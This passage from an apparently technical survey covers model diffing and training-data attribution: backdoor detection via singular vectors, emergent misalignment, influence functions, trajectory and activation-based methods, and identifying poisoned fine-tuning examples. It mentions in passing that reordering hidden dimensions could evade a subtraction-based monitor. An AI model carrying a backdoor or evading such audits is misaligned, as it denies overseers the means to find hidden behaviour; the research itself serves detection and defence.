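Researchers can sometimes identify what a model was fine-tuned on without access to the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this by comparing the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text. Narrow fine-tuning seems to bias activations even on unrelated inputs. A backdoor is harder to find this way if its effect appears only after the trigger.

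Singular-vector monitoring also needs activations. The directions can be computed from the weights without any data, but the normal range of activations along them has to be measured on ordinary conversations. The monitor flags a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so auditing conversations without the trigger would not find it.

### Is the behaviour in the top directions?

The method assumes that fine-tuning puts an important behaviour among the directions with the largest singular values. The evidence supports this loosely, since the directions in the following examples all ranked in the top thirteen, but watching only the first would have missed most of them. In the model with poisoned feedback, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts ranked twelfth in its matrix. Two published steering examples used directions ranked first and eleventh for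 Harry Potter, and second, third and thirteenth for biology.

There is no strong reason to expect the ranking by singular value to match each part's effect on behaviour exactly. A part's contribution is σ_i(v_i · a), so a part with σ = 1 and v · a = 50 adds more than one with σ = 5 and v · a = 5. A large singular value means that an input along v_i would change the output a lot, but such inputs may not occur. Fine-tuning may also make its largest changes for something common, such as the format of answers, and much smaller ones for a rare trigger.

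LoRA is an easier case because it limits the rank of the update. If the rank is at most 20, the method monitors every direction in which the update can write. Zhong and Raghunathan found the method more reliable on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones, which is consistent with some behaviour falling outside the top 20 directions, a number they chose empirically. The misses could also come from ranges that were too wide.

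Subtracting the base weights clearly matters. When singular vectors were taken from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection stayed at 100% for two of the five models with poisoned feedback but fell to 7% for another, no better than chance at the false positive rate of about 10%. However, an attacker could evade the method by reordering the model's hidden dimensions, so that subtraction no longer compares corresponding weights. The unusually large difference would reveal the reordering, but not the backdoor.

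### Mixing two checkpoints

Masks can assign credit to parts of an update by testing them. In the appendix to *Matryoshka Attribution* on emergent misalignment, Arora and colleagues run a model with the weights

θ = θ_base + α ⊙ (θ_tuned − θ_base),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At α = 0 a weight has its base value, and at α = 1 its fine-tuned value. They use one mask value for each neuron's vector of weights in a matrix, and an equivalent unit in attention. Their mask-learning method then ranks these units by how much restoring their changes reduces the loss on the fine-tuning data.

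In the 2×2 example, we can treat each row as one unit. Keeping only the second row of ΔW gives a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 5). It outputs (10, 29) on the trigger, as the fine-tuned model does, and (5, −3) on the ordinary prompt, as the base model does. This mask separates two effects of fine-tuning without using singular vectors.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as misleading medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Arora and colleagues studied this alongside simpler cases that can be scored without an AI judge. In one, they trained models to answer French prompts in German and checked whether the models also answered English prompts in German. Others used pirate speech, British spelling, or all-capitals text. They trained each model on 7,200 examples and held out 800 more for testing. The comparison methods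 were gradient scores and a random ordering of the same units.

The highest-ranked 0.1% of the update recovered nearly all of the improvement in loss on held-out examples. It recovered less of the improvement on the training examples, which suggests that much of the rest of the update stores details of those examples. Less than 1% of the update was enough to restore the trained behaviour on prompts like those used in training, but restoring its spread to other prompts usually took a larger share. On some datasets, a subset usually smaller than 0.1% of the update kept the trained behaviour and almost eliminated the spread.

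The results varied on whether unwanted generalisation has its own weights. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the narrow and broad effects of fine-tuning on bad medical advice appeared together as more of the update was added, and so did those of fine-tuning on British spelling. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects of the task involving capital letters were similarly entangled.

Arora and colleagues generated answers with only the selected changes in place, so their results are direct evidence that those changes are enough to produce the behaviour. The results don't rule out that the other 99.9% of the changes could produce it too. The ranking covers a whole dataset, so explaining one answer would still require the activations on that prompt. Unlike singular-vector monitoring, the method needs the fine-tuning data, so it suits developers better than outsiders examining a downloaded model.

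### Comparing neurons before and after

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Learned features are harder to match. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, but its sparsity penalty can make a feature that both models share look new in the fine-tuned model.

Several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model had already learned. *Feature Drift* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model reconstruct the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's own. Fine-tuning changed when the features were active. Some came to respond to harmful instructions, and interventions on them confirmed that they affected refusal. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found that about 3% of neurons were specific to reasoning both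 before and after a model's reasoning training, compared with about 8% of features trained to capture the difference between the two models. A language model assigned these labels, so the percentages are rough, and they do not measure what any neuron contributed.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by comparing neurons directly. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a backdoor, emergent misalignment, or a trait acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Because the trained behaviour was known, they could check whether an audit of the weights found it. In their account, fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. This would explain why a small update can have a large effect, because it only has to connect an existing function to a new kind of input.

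They applied the same comparison to models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and those whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan's partial recovery of Zephyr-RMU's answers fits this account, because removing a few directions from the activations could not have supplied facts that the weights no longer contained.

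## Tracing an output to training examples with gradients

Comparing two checkpoints can show what fine-tuning changed, but not which examples caused the change. With the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the final weights are

θ_T = θ_0 − Σ_t η_t Σ_(z in B_t) ∇ℓ(θ_t, z).

η_t is the learning rate at step t, B_t is the batch of examples used in that step, and ∇ℓ(θ_t, z) is the gradient of the loss on example z. The final weights reflect only the sum of the updates. If training raised a weight by 0.5, one example may have added 0.7 while another subtracted 0.2, or the two may have added 0.3 and 0.2. Saved checkpoints divide this sum into shorter stretches of training, but each stretch still combines contributions from many examples.

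Attributing an output to training examples requires the training data as well as the weights. Even a complete list of updates would not be enough to determine how one example affected the output, because each update depends on the weights at the time. Removing the example would have slightly changed every later gradient, and the model might have learned the same thing from other examples.

### What it means to remove an example

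Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's influence directly by training again without it. The result depends on whether the rest of the run stays the same. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models.

Suppose the logit of some word averages 2.0 over many runs that include a certain example and 1.9 over many runs that leave it out. In the one run that produced the model in use, removing that example might lower the logit from 2.3 to 1.6. The average effect is 0.1 and the effect in this run is 0.7. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the expected error of a prediction f̂ of the retrained model's output f accordingly:

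E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The last term is the variation between training runs, which no attribution method can reduce. It vanishes if we fix the initial weights and the data order, and the counterfactual then concerns one specific model. This version fits the question of what produced a given output. Someone choosing data for a future model needs at least the average over runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) also look for examples that change how widely outputs vary between runs, even if the mean stays the same.

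In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an influence by three choices: the behaviour measured, the change made to the example and the training process that follows. They tested these choices on a simple image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the influences accurately. They ranked the same examples by the effect of taking one extra training step on each, and again by the effect of slightly reweighting each before training to the minimum. The two rankings were almost unrelated, so two methods can disagree without either making an error.

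### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They estimate the effect of removal without retraining. Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss L over N training examples, and give example z a small extra weight ε. The new minimum θ(ε) must still have a gradient of zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0.

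Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(θ, z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q, the output we want to explain, then rises by about

I(z, q) = (1/N) ∇ℓ(θ, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z).

A positive score means the example helped the model produce q. The target is usually the query's loss, but it can be any number with a gradient, such as the difference between two logits.

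The inverse Hessian converts a gradient into a shift in the loss's minimum, and the shift is larger where the loss is flatter. A gradient of 1 moves the minimum by ¼ per unit of ε where the curvature is 4, and by 100 per unit where the curvature is 0.01.

The estimate can be checked exactly in a model with one weight, θ. If the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², the best θ is the mean, which is 3 for the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The gradient for the 6 is −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by −1. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is too small by a factor of N/(N − 1), which would hardly matter with 1,000 numbers.

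The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that removing an example is a small enough change for a straight-line estimate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Training tends to stop early, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Where the loss is flat, the curvature is zero and has no inverse.

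The usual fix, damping, adds a constant to every curvature. With a constant of 0.1, a flat direction gets a factor of 10 instead of infinity. But damping also changes what the influence function estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises work by Juhan Bae and colleagues showing that practical influence functions can track a "proximal" response instead of leave-one-out retraining. Roughly, this is how the trained model would change under the reweighting if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions.

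### Comparing gradients directly

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian. One SGD step on example z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(θ, z), so it lowers the query's loss by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds these products over saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ_k η_k ∇ℓ(θ_k, q) · ∇ℓ(θ_k, z).

The method doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the training loss, but it doesn't account for how later training may have undone or amplified the change from each step. A variant that uses only the final checkpoint takes less compute.

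The dot product has a simple structure in a linear layer, and most of a transformer's weights are in such layers. Let the layer compute y_t = W a_t at token t, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t. Raising the weight from input j to output i by a small amount changes output i by a_tj times that amount, and the loss by g_ti · a_tj times that amount. Adding up over tokens gives

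∂ℓ/∂W = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ.

To compare this with a query's gradient, Σ_s g′_s a′_sᵀ, we multiply matching entries and add the results. The sums over i and j separate:

⟨∂ℓ/∂W, ∂ℓ′/∂W⟩ = Σ_t Σ_s (a_t · a′_s)(g_t · g′_s).

Two examples' gradients are therefore similar if the examples have tokens with similar activations and similar output gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare gradients without building them in full.

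Suppose the last layer assigns probabilities to two tokens, A and B. Its output gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other. The query has the activation (1, 2) and a probability of 0.5 for A, the correct token, so its output gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). The table compares three training examples with the query.

| Activation | Probability of A | Right token | Activation similarity | Output-gradient similarity | Product |
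|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | A | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | B | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| (3, 1) | 0.99 | A | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The activation similarity is 5 for every example, so a method that uses it as a substitute for influence could not separate them. The output gradient distinguishes an example that taught the right answer from one that taught the wrong one. But it gives almost no influence to the example with a probability of 0.99, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. That example may have been important early in training, which is a reason to look at earlier checkpoints.

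### EK-FAC and projections

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the gradient has 589,824 entries, and the Hessian has that many rows and columns. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces it with two matrices of 768 by 768. One, A, is the average of a aᵀ over the data, and the other, G, is the average of g gᵀ. With these in place of the Hessian, the comparison of two gradients becomes

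Σ_t Σ_s (a_tᵀ A⁻¹ a′_s)(g_tᵀ G⁻¹ g′_s).

This discounts whatever most examples have in common. Suppose the first entry of the activation is usually large, with a mean square of 100, while the second has a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. For a query with activation (10, 1), a training example with (10, 0) has a plain similarity of 100, and one with (0, 2) has 2. Dividing each entry's contribution by its mean square changes these to 1 and 2, so the example that shares the rarer property now ranks higher.

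EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. Roger Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from this correction in their experiments and used K-FAC.

Because the similarity is a sum over tokens, it also shows which words in a training text contributed. Liu and colleagues asked why Pythia-410M might complete "Michael Jordan attended Emsley A. Laney High School in" with "Wilmington", and scored a paragraph that states the fact. With plain gradients, the word "in" scored highest, and the whole paragraph received some credit. With K-FAC and EK-FAC, the first part of "Wilmington" scored highest, and the text after the school's name received almost no credit.

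Projection methods shrink the gradients before comparing them. Multiplying two long vectors by the same random matrix with few rows roughly preserves their dot product. TRAK projects the whole gradient of a layer, while LoGRA projects activations and output gradients separately, so the formula above still applies. TrackStar projects gradients and then corrects for directions that many of them share, much as K-FAC does. These methods save storage and time but add some noise.

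### Following an example through training

Trajectory methods estimate what happened after the model used an example. Suppose we leave z out of step t* and repeat the rest of the run exactly. Let δ_t be the difference between the new weights and the original ones. Right after step t*, it is η∇ℓ(θ_t*, z), the push that z would have given, with the opposite sign. At each later step both runs subtract a gradient, and their gradients differ by about H_t δ_t, so

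δ_(t+1) ≈ (I − η_t H_t) δ_t,

where H_t is the Hessian of that step's batch loss and I is the identity matrix. Applying this until the end of training gives the SGD-influence formula, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019:

ℓ(θ′_T, q) − ℓ(θ_T, q) ≈ η_t* · ∇ℓ(θ_T, q)ᵀ · [Π (I − η_t H_t)] · ∇ℓ(θ_t*, z),

with the product running over the steps after t*. From right to left, the terms are:

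- ∇ℓ(θ_t*, z) is the example's gradient when the model used it, not at the end of training.
- Each factor I − η_t H_t is the effect of one later step on the remaining difference.
- ∇ℓ(θ_T, q) converts the difference that is left in the final weights into a change in the query's loss.
- η_t* is the size of the step that used the example. (If the loss is an average over the batch, it must be divided by the batch size.)

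With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the difference an early example made to the weights by 0.8, leaving about 11% after ten steps. With a curvature of −2, the factor is 1.2, and the difference grows about sixfold over the same ten steps. An early example's effect can therefore almost disappear or grow enough to change the rest of training substantially.

The formula also connects the other methods. If we set every factor to 1 and evaluate the query's gradient at each use, summing over an example's uses gives TracIn. If the curvature stays at 2 and training uses the example at every step, the contributions sum to 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5, the inverse of the curvature, as in an influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions as a limit of this kind without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

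MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly by backpropagating through the entire training process. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image classifier, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). For the language model Gemma-2B after instruction tuning, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

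Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing a training example. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but small modifications can often make them so.

### Allowing for AdamW

The SGD-influence formula describes plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all current language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one weight usually has gradients of about 0.01 and another of about 1, AdamW moves both by similar amounts, while the SGD formula assumes the second moves a hundred times as far. Removing an example also changes the running averages, which affect later steps.

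Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version that follows the weights and both averages through the rest of training. They tested it by removing 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time, retraining after each removal, and correlating the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. The models were GPT-2, trained on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.2-1B, trained on 512 instructions with answers.

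| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

Accounting for AdamW in the formula helped at every learning rate. A reverse test supports the explanation that the formula has to match the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained a small image classifier with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula scored 0.808 and the AdamW formula 0.036.

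The better formula still fails when steps are large, as the fall from 0.665 to 0.276 on Llama shows. Each step adds an error because the straight-line estimate ignores changes in the Hessian. Larger steps add larger errors, and the errors accumulate. For GPT-2 at its highest learning rate, with 256-token passages, doubling the number of passages and therefore steps reduced the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. Estimates for examples from the last few steps were close to perfect even at high learning rates.

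Liu and colleagues later compared several methods on the same runs. They trained three models further on 512 sequences of 128 tokens each, in a single pass of 16 steps. To get reference values, they repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and recorded the change in loss on 64 held-out queries. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference values over the 50 sequences, averaged over the queries. A dash means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed.

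| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, all weights | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW formula, sample of weights | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

SOURCE is a trajectory method that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. The difference between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to rank the AdamW formula above MAGIC, especially with one training run per model. A more useful result is the gap between methods that follow the run closely and those that use only the final checkpoint.

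These conditions are favourable because there were few steps, the learning rates were small and the replay was exact. The experiments also cover only the last stage of training. The three models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, and the scores divide credit among 512 sequences that adjusted them slightly. For most outputs of such a model, the most influential examples are probably in the earlier data.

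### When the predictions fail

Even MAGIC has done poorly on longer training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and checked the scores by retraining without random sets of text blocks. Over windows of 100 steps in the 152-million-parameter model, the scores' correlation with the retraining results was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps, and nearly half of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth made the scores finite but no more useful, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

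Changing the training data based on influence functions has also failed to produce the predicted effects. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on how likely a model is to decline unanswerable questions. They deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and retrained four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and did not grow steadily with the weight.

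A second experiment on refusing harmful requests had similar results. On one benchmark, the original OLMo2-7B scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and so did deleting those that supposedly weakened it. Deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806.

The ranking did identify examples related to the behaviour, even though it did not predict the effect of deleting them. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage declining to answer, behaviour usually changed in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote random examples.

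Other filtering experiments have also been disappointing. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove habits such as bold formatting from OLMo by filtering its fine-tuning data, but most of the habits hardly changed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Zachary Coalson and colleagues to make Pythia-160M less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores combined contributions from toxic passages with contributions from shared function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text, as one might expect from a sum over all pairs of tokens. Suppressing small clusters of high-scoring tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

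### A controlled evaluation

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring training examples contributed to the output. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a word like "anymore" that normally needs a negation. Accuracy on that construction fell from 86% to 54%, so the model had learned much of it from the removed sentences. The researchers then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query had the property.

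To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on an ungrammatical version of the query from its influence on the grammatical version. For the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences retrieved by the best methods had the property for one construction ("there are few cars"), and up to 51% did for two others, including "anymore". For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was only 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%. K-FAC did best on grammar, and comparing plain gradients did worst.

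Facts were harder to trace. A hit had to mention both names in the fact, such as Paris and France for the question of which country Paris is the capital of. At most 35% of the top ten examples did so in one model and 26% in the other. With K-FAC on the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text a large share of the gradient.

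But a sentence that lacks the full fact may still be a correct attribution. Removing every matching sentence lowered accuracy on facts by only about three percentage points, so the models must have relied partly on other evidence. The study shows that influence scores tend to identify relevant text. It did not remove the high-scoring sentences and retrain, so it cannot show whether the scores predict how much those sentences affect the model.

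*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested influence scores by retraining, using 270 models with 67 million parameters each. For 15 grammatical constructions, removing the highest-scoring sentences that only indirectly support the construction hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports using influence scores to choose groups of examples, but the study does not claim that the scores predict the size of the effect.

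### What separates the successes from the failures

The learning rate and the length of training after an example have the clearest effect. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate with the same models and data, and the correlation fell as the learning rate rose. The evidence on length is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues changed both the batch size and the number of steps in their shorter tests. But both results are expected from the SGD-influence formula, since it multiplies one approximate factor per step.

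The size of the change also matters. A derivative describes a tiny reweighting of one example. Deleting 2.5% of the data is a much larger change, and the deleted examples may be redundant. As with redundant units, adding up their separate scores would then miss their joint effect. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because MAGIC accurately predicted the effect of removing random 1% subsets. But a random subset rarely contains every example of one behaviour, whereas a subset chosen for its influence on that behaviour might contain most of them.

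Luo and colleagues also tested their scores on a harder task than the retraining tests did. The scores predicted the probability of particular written refusals, but the researchers measured whether the model declined new questions, and a small change in probability may not change any answer. They also used EK-FAC at the final checkpoint, which did less well than trajectory methods in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Differences between random runs are a less likely cause, because Luo and colleagues kept the order of the data fixed.

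An attribution that is correct for one training run may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues scored how much the same blocks of text helped or harmed the model in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The kinds of text that mattered were more consistent, with worked arithmetic examples over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks across these runs. When Lee and colleagues deleted all of these examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 new problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

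## Tracing an output to training examples with activations

Gradient methods need a backward pass for every training example they score. Another approach uses less compute: it runs each example forward once, stores a vector of activations, and retrieves the examples whose vectors are closest to the output's. One common version, RepSim, takes the last layer's activations at the final token and compares them by cosine similarity. Others average over all the tokens or use a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for search. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built this kind of retrieval into their model Steerling-8B, which can look up training data similar to any passage it generates.

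### The missing sign

In a linear layer, the similarity of two examples' gradients is the similarity of their input activations times the similarity of their output gradients, as the previous section showed. Activation methods use only the similarity of the input activations.

| | Input activation | Output gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Query | (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |

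The activations have an inner product of 1, so they look similar, but the weight gradients have an inner product of −2. A training step on the first example with a learning rate of 0.1 changes w by (−0.2, 0). This lowers y on the query by 0.2 and raises the query's loss by about 0.2, because that loss falls as y rises. An activation search would return this example as a likely source of the output, although training on it makes the output less likely.

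Ignoring the sign does little harm if all the similar examples push the output the same way, or if someone only wants text on the same topic. For example, a person checking what the training data contains about a medicine would want to see both the passages that recommend it and those that warn against it.

Searching for training examples with similar activations can be badly misleading when the data contain opposite responses to similar prompts. Suppose one fine-tuning example answers a harmful request and another refuses the same request. In a language model that processes text from left to right, activations on the prompt don't depend on the response that follows, so the two examples have identical vectors at the last prompt token. No search based on those vectors could identify which example taught the model to comply. Taking the activations from the response would separate the two, but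 their distance from the query still wouldn't show whether each example made the model more or less likely to comply.

### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

The training example that most resembles an output may not be the one that most affects it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 365 million web passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages with each of three methods: BM25, a standard search method based on shared words; Gecko, an embedding model; and TrackStar, their own gradient method. They checked whether each passage stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage separately and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

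| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar found fewer passages that stated the fact, but its passages changed the prediction more. Some gave indirect evidence, as when the top passage for a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Others seem to have made an answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly identified "Présent" as an English word, one of the top results was a web page with many repetitions of a notice that an entry was only available in English and other languages. A few results were noise, such as a podcast listing for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

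The test probably favours TrackStar, because the effect of one extra training step is almost exactly what a gradient inner product estimates. The test doesn't show what would have happened if the passage had been missing from the start, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* showed how far two such measures can diverge. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have a tiny gradient by the end of training. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. They also found that the passages with high gradient scores stated the fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer.

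BM25's success depends on the training examples sharing words with the output being traced. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, attributes similar results in earlier tests to this overlap. In its own test of fact retrieval, gradient methods beat both BM25 and RepSim. Retraining without the examples that the gradient methods retrieved also changed the model's factual predictions most.

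Training data can also cause outputs that look nothing like it. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code can lead a model to give harmful advice about everyday life. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of such harmful answers with those of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on the insecure code, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before fine-tuning (chance would be 50%). In a Qwen model, the figure rose from 55.2% to 60.4%. But some of the separation may simply reflect that the models were fine-tuned only on the insecure examples.

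A second experiment by Reddy and colleagues is stronger evidence because it involved retraining. They removed the 20% of a general fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Few of the removed examples looked harmful. The success rate of an automated attack on Qwen 3 1.7B fell from 47.7% to 37%. When they instead removed the 20% that a language model rated least safe based on content, the rate was 47.3%.

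### Scoring examples along a direction

An activation search compares training data with one particular output, which may share irrelevant words or topics with many examples. If the question is about a general behaviour, one can instead score examples along a direction in activation space that stands for it, such as sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from an influence function and simplify it step by step. Let v be the direction, a the activations at one layer, q a query and z a training example with prompt x and response y. Concept Influence uses v · a(q) as the target instead of the query's loss. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means z strengthened the concept, it is

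−∇_θ(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ ℓ(z).

Four simplifications of this formula lead to two cheaper methods:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes −vᵀ J_q J_zᵀ ∇_a ℓ(z), where J_q and J_z hold the derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights.
2. Replace J_q J_zᵀ with the identity as well, which leaves −v · ∇_a ℓ(z). This no longer accounts for how a weight change made for one input carries over to another.
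3. Replace the gradient with the difference between the activations on the training response y and on the model's own response y′ to the same prompt. This gives Projection Difference, v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], which researchers had already used in work on "persona vectors".
4. Leave out the model's own response. This gives Vector Filter, v · a(x, y).

The last step matters if the model already behaves as the example teaches. Suppose one training response scores 5 along v and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 4.8, while another training response scores 3 and the model's own answer scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher. Projection Difference gives them 0.2 and 3, so it ranks the second higher, which is the right order for judging what training would change.

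Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the new model was.

For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, Projection Difference beat it on two of them. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, presumably because a wrong calculation doesn't look malicious, even if training on it encourages malice. On the opinion and medical advice data, which are closer to the behaviour being rated, the simpler methods beat ordinary influence functions.

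Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the Hessian.

Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, also did well on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

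These methods need a direction for the behaviour, so someone must already know what to look for. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing learned features before and after training a backdoor into a 33-million-parameter model. The features that were new after training identified the poisoned examples with an average precision of about 0.95, without any information about the trigger.

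### Adding the gradient of an activation

Representation gradient tracing (RepT) keeps some information about the direction in which an example pushes the model, without computing gradients for the weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each example by joining the activation at the last prompt token to the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first response token, both taken from the same layer. They then rank training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and the query's. To choose the layer, they look for the point where activations in consecutive layers are least similar, and use the last layer if there is no clear minimum.

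They fine-tuned three chat models on ordinary instructions mixed with planted examples. The planted examples made up 5% of the data for harmful answers and backdoors, and 10% for false facts. The table gives the share of planted examples among the top 100 results for Llama-2-7B.

| Planted examples | RepT | Best of six gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 99.6% | 42.5% |
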